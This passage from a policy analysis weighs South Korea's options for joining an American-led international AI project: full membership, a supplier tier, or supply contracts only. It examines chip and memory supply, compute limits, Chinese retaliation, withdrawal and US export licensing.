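Korea would have a stronger claim to full membership if it could contribute to the AI itself. Its government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers (Lee, 2026, *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation*). In July 2026 President Lee Jae Myung presented his own "San Francisco AI Declaration", which set out Korea's hopes for technological cooperation with the United States and is separate from the Pax Silica text of November (Cherney and Yang).

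Computing capacity is South Korea's most promising contribution after chips. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 accelerators to the Korean government and four large companies, only about 4 percent of the number Epoch AI expects it to sell in 2026. The new plans are much larger. They include a 2-gigawatt SK Telecom data centre, according to Yi's account of the San Francisco meetings. Based on Nvidia's power figure for its Rubin accelerators, the centre could hold 800,000 of them. But it would need a great deal of power in a country that imports nearly all its fuel, and North Korean missiles could reach it as easily as they can reach the memory fabs.

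Samsung's foundry could also be valuable, particularly to a project without Taiwan, because it is one of the few that can make advanced processors. Samsung's agreement with the American chip designer Broadcom covers this work as well as memory (Nam (2026), in *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms*). The science ministry and AMD have also agreed to set up an AI research centre in Korea (Nam (2026), in *AMD, science ministry team up to set up AI R&D center*).

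Korean companies, including LG, Naver, SK Telecom and Upstage, have built capable language models, and the government has paid for several teams to develop more. These models are useful for Korean-language tasks and local industry, but they trail the leading American ones. Belfield lists Britain and Canada as sources of AI talent and South Korea as a source of chips. That seems a fair description of what an American-led project would want from each. Korean researchers could still join such a project individually after vetting.

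Korea could probably contribute more to testing models than to training them. It belongs to the international network of government AI safety institutes. In June 2026 it became the fourth country to form an AI security partnership with OpenAI, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). Such cooperation does not require a copy of the weights or a seat on the board.

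Full membership could also conflict with Korea's own ambitions, since Seoul would be giving up an independent frontier programme in exchange for about 2 percent of the votes. Under Forethought's draft, members may not train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's approval. If each of Korea's 260,000 accelerators sustained 9 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, together they would reach that limit in about seven weeks. No Korean developer has all of the accelerators, because they have different owners, but the planned data centres would make the limit a constraint.

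### Three forms of membership

South Korea could be a full member, join a supplier tier with restricted access, or stay outside while its companies sell to the project. No published proposal covers all the terms that matter, so the table gives plausible terms for each option.

| Term | Full membership | Supplier tier | Supply contracts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | About 2% of shares and one of nine founders' votes | A vote on memory supply and chip security, consultation on the rest | None |
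| Access | Part of the encrypted weights, project plans and local data centres | Use of the models over a network, but no weights | Models on general sale |
| Priority of supply | A treaty duty backed by Korean law | The same duty, for a fixed quantity at market prices | Agreed quantities, with damages for non-delivery |
| Plants in China | Limits on expansion and Chinese tools, plus Korean export controls | The same limits, in return for multi-year American maintenance licences | Only the conditions in American licences |
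| Compensation for Chinese retaliation | A fund paid for by all members | A fund for losses caused by the agreement | None, unless the price includes it |
| Exit | Long notice and return of all sensitive material | Two years' notice, with existing orders still filled | When the contract ends |

The supplier tier would require almost as much from Korea as full membership but give it less influence, so Seoul would have little reason to accept unless it could count on the licences and compensation. A duty to supply the project first at below-market prices would effectively be a tax on Samsung and SK Hynix. Belfield suggests that a project could promise to buy the next generation of AI chips in advance. A similar promise for HBM would give the companies a reason to build capacity for the project instead of diverting stacks from other customers.

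Contracts are the simplest form and already exist. The Korea Times' *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (2026) describes supply agreements between companies, announced in San Francisco in July. These agreements require no approval from the National Assembly and give Beijing less to object to, but they leave governments to decide how to handle leaks, export controls and priority in an emergency when those issues arise.

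### If Beijing threatens the Xi'an plant

Suppose Beijing told Seoul that inspectors would close Samsung's Xi'an plant unless Korea delayed a project decision by six months. As a full member, Korea could comply by abstaining, but under the rule requiring six of nine founders to approve, its abstention would delay the decision only if three others also held back. The threat would be much more dangerous if Korea had a kill switch it could use alone.

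In a supplier tier, Seoul would have no vote on the decision, so Beijing would have to ask it to interrupt HBM deliveries instead. Seoul could refuse that more easily, because complying would hurt Korean companies and anger the country's most important ally. If South Korea had only contracts, Beijing would have even less to demand from its government, but it could still pressure Samsung directly, and Samsung would face that threat without any promise of help.

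Compensation would make refusal easier in the first two forms. The CFR workshop recommended that Seoul and Washington discuss how to build collective resilience against Chinese retaliation, and noted that Chip 4 had no equivalent of a military alliance's promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. Pax Silica has not filled the gap. The San Francisco Declaration addresses economic coercion, but its fund would be small. The State Department has announced that it intends to provide $250 million, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish whether any of it had been spent.

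That is far too little for a serious dispute. If SK Hynix lost its Chinese customers for six months, half of its losses might be about $2 billion in a chip shortage and $8 billion in a glut. A fund should also exclude plant capacity added after Korea joined. Otherwise, Samsung could expand in Xi'an knowing that Korea's partners would bear part of the risk.

China might well punish South Korea just for joining. China's Science and Technology Daily attacked even the San Francisco Declaration, and a joint project to build the most powerful AI would give China far more to object to. Korean negotiators would be wise to settle the compensation for any retaliation before they signed.

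### If a new Korean government wants to leave

A South Korean president elected in 2030 might decide that the project harmed relations with China or took too much memory from Korean buyers, and want to withdraw. Belfield sees the right to withdraw as protecting allies, because Washington would have to keep most of them reasonably content. But each member that leaves takes its knowledge with it. Forethought's draft treaty has no procedure for withdrawal.

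If Korea joined as a full member and later left, the other members could re-encrypt the weights, divide them among the remaining founders, and move sensitive work out of Korean data centres. But they could not erase what Korean officials had learned about the project's defences or its next models. A long notice period would give them time to change their security, but it would also keep a reluctant member inside, so Korea should lose access to new secrets on the day it gives notice.

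Korea would do much less harm by leaving a supplier tier, because it would know few secrets about the models. It would lose network access and compensation, and Samsung and SK Hynix would continue to fill existing orders. Two years' notice would let the project build a reserve of memory stacks and order more from Micron, although Micron could not replace Korean supply in that time.

Ordinary contracts would give the project the most continuity if a new government wanted to withdraw, as long as they run past the election and the quantities are firm. The government could end South Korea's membership by leaving the organisation, but to stop deliveries it would have to pass a law or impose an export control.

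### If Washington refuses a tool licence

A refused licence would test whether the agreement also bound the United States. Suppose Korea had accepted limits on its companies' Chinese plants, and the Commerce Department then refused to license replacement parts for SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi. As a full member, Korea could complain to the board, but its small vote would not get SK Hynix the parts. American agencies issue the licences under American law, and neither Forethought's nor Belfield's proposal gives partners a say in them.

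A supplier agreement could address the problem by making each side's duties depend on the other's. Washington would promise maintenance licences for several years, and Korea's limits on Chinese tools would lapse if Washington broke that promise. The agreement should not cover expansion, which Washington has good security reasons to refuse. American officials would probably resist even the maintenance promise, and Congress could override it by banning the servicing of chipmaking machines in China. Korea could then at least install Chinese tools without breaching the agreement.

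With contracts alone, the companies would have to bargain for themselves, as SK Hynix did over Dalian. They could ask American customers to lobby for them or charge more for HBM to cover the risk. But they would have no claim against Washington, and HBM customers have little interest in a plant that makes ordinary memory.

The United States could also withdraw Korea's access to the AI models, as it did with Anthropic's newest ones in June 2026. Network access under a supplier agreement would be just as easy to stop. A full copy of the weights in Korea would solve that problem but create the risk of theft that the supplier tier is meant to avoid. A better safeguard would let Korea suspend its priority duty while Washington withheld access. American AI companies would then have a reason to oppose a cutoff, because they might have to wait longer for memory.
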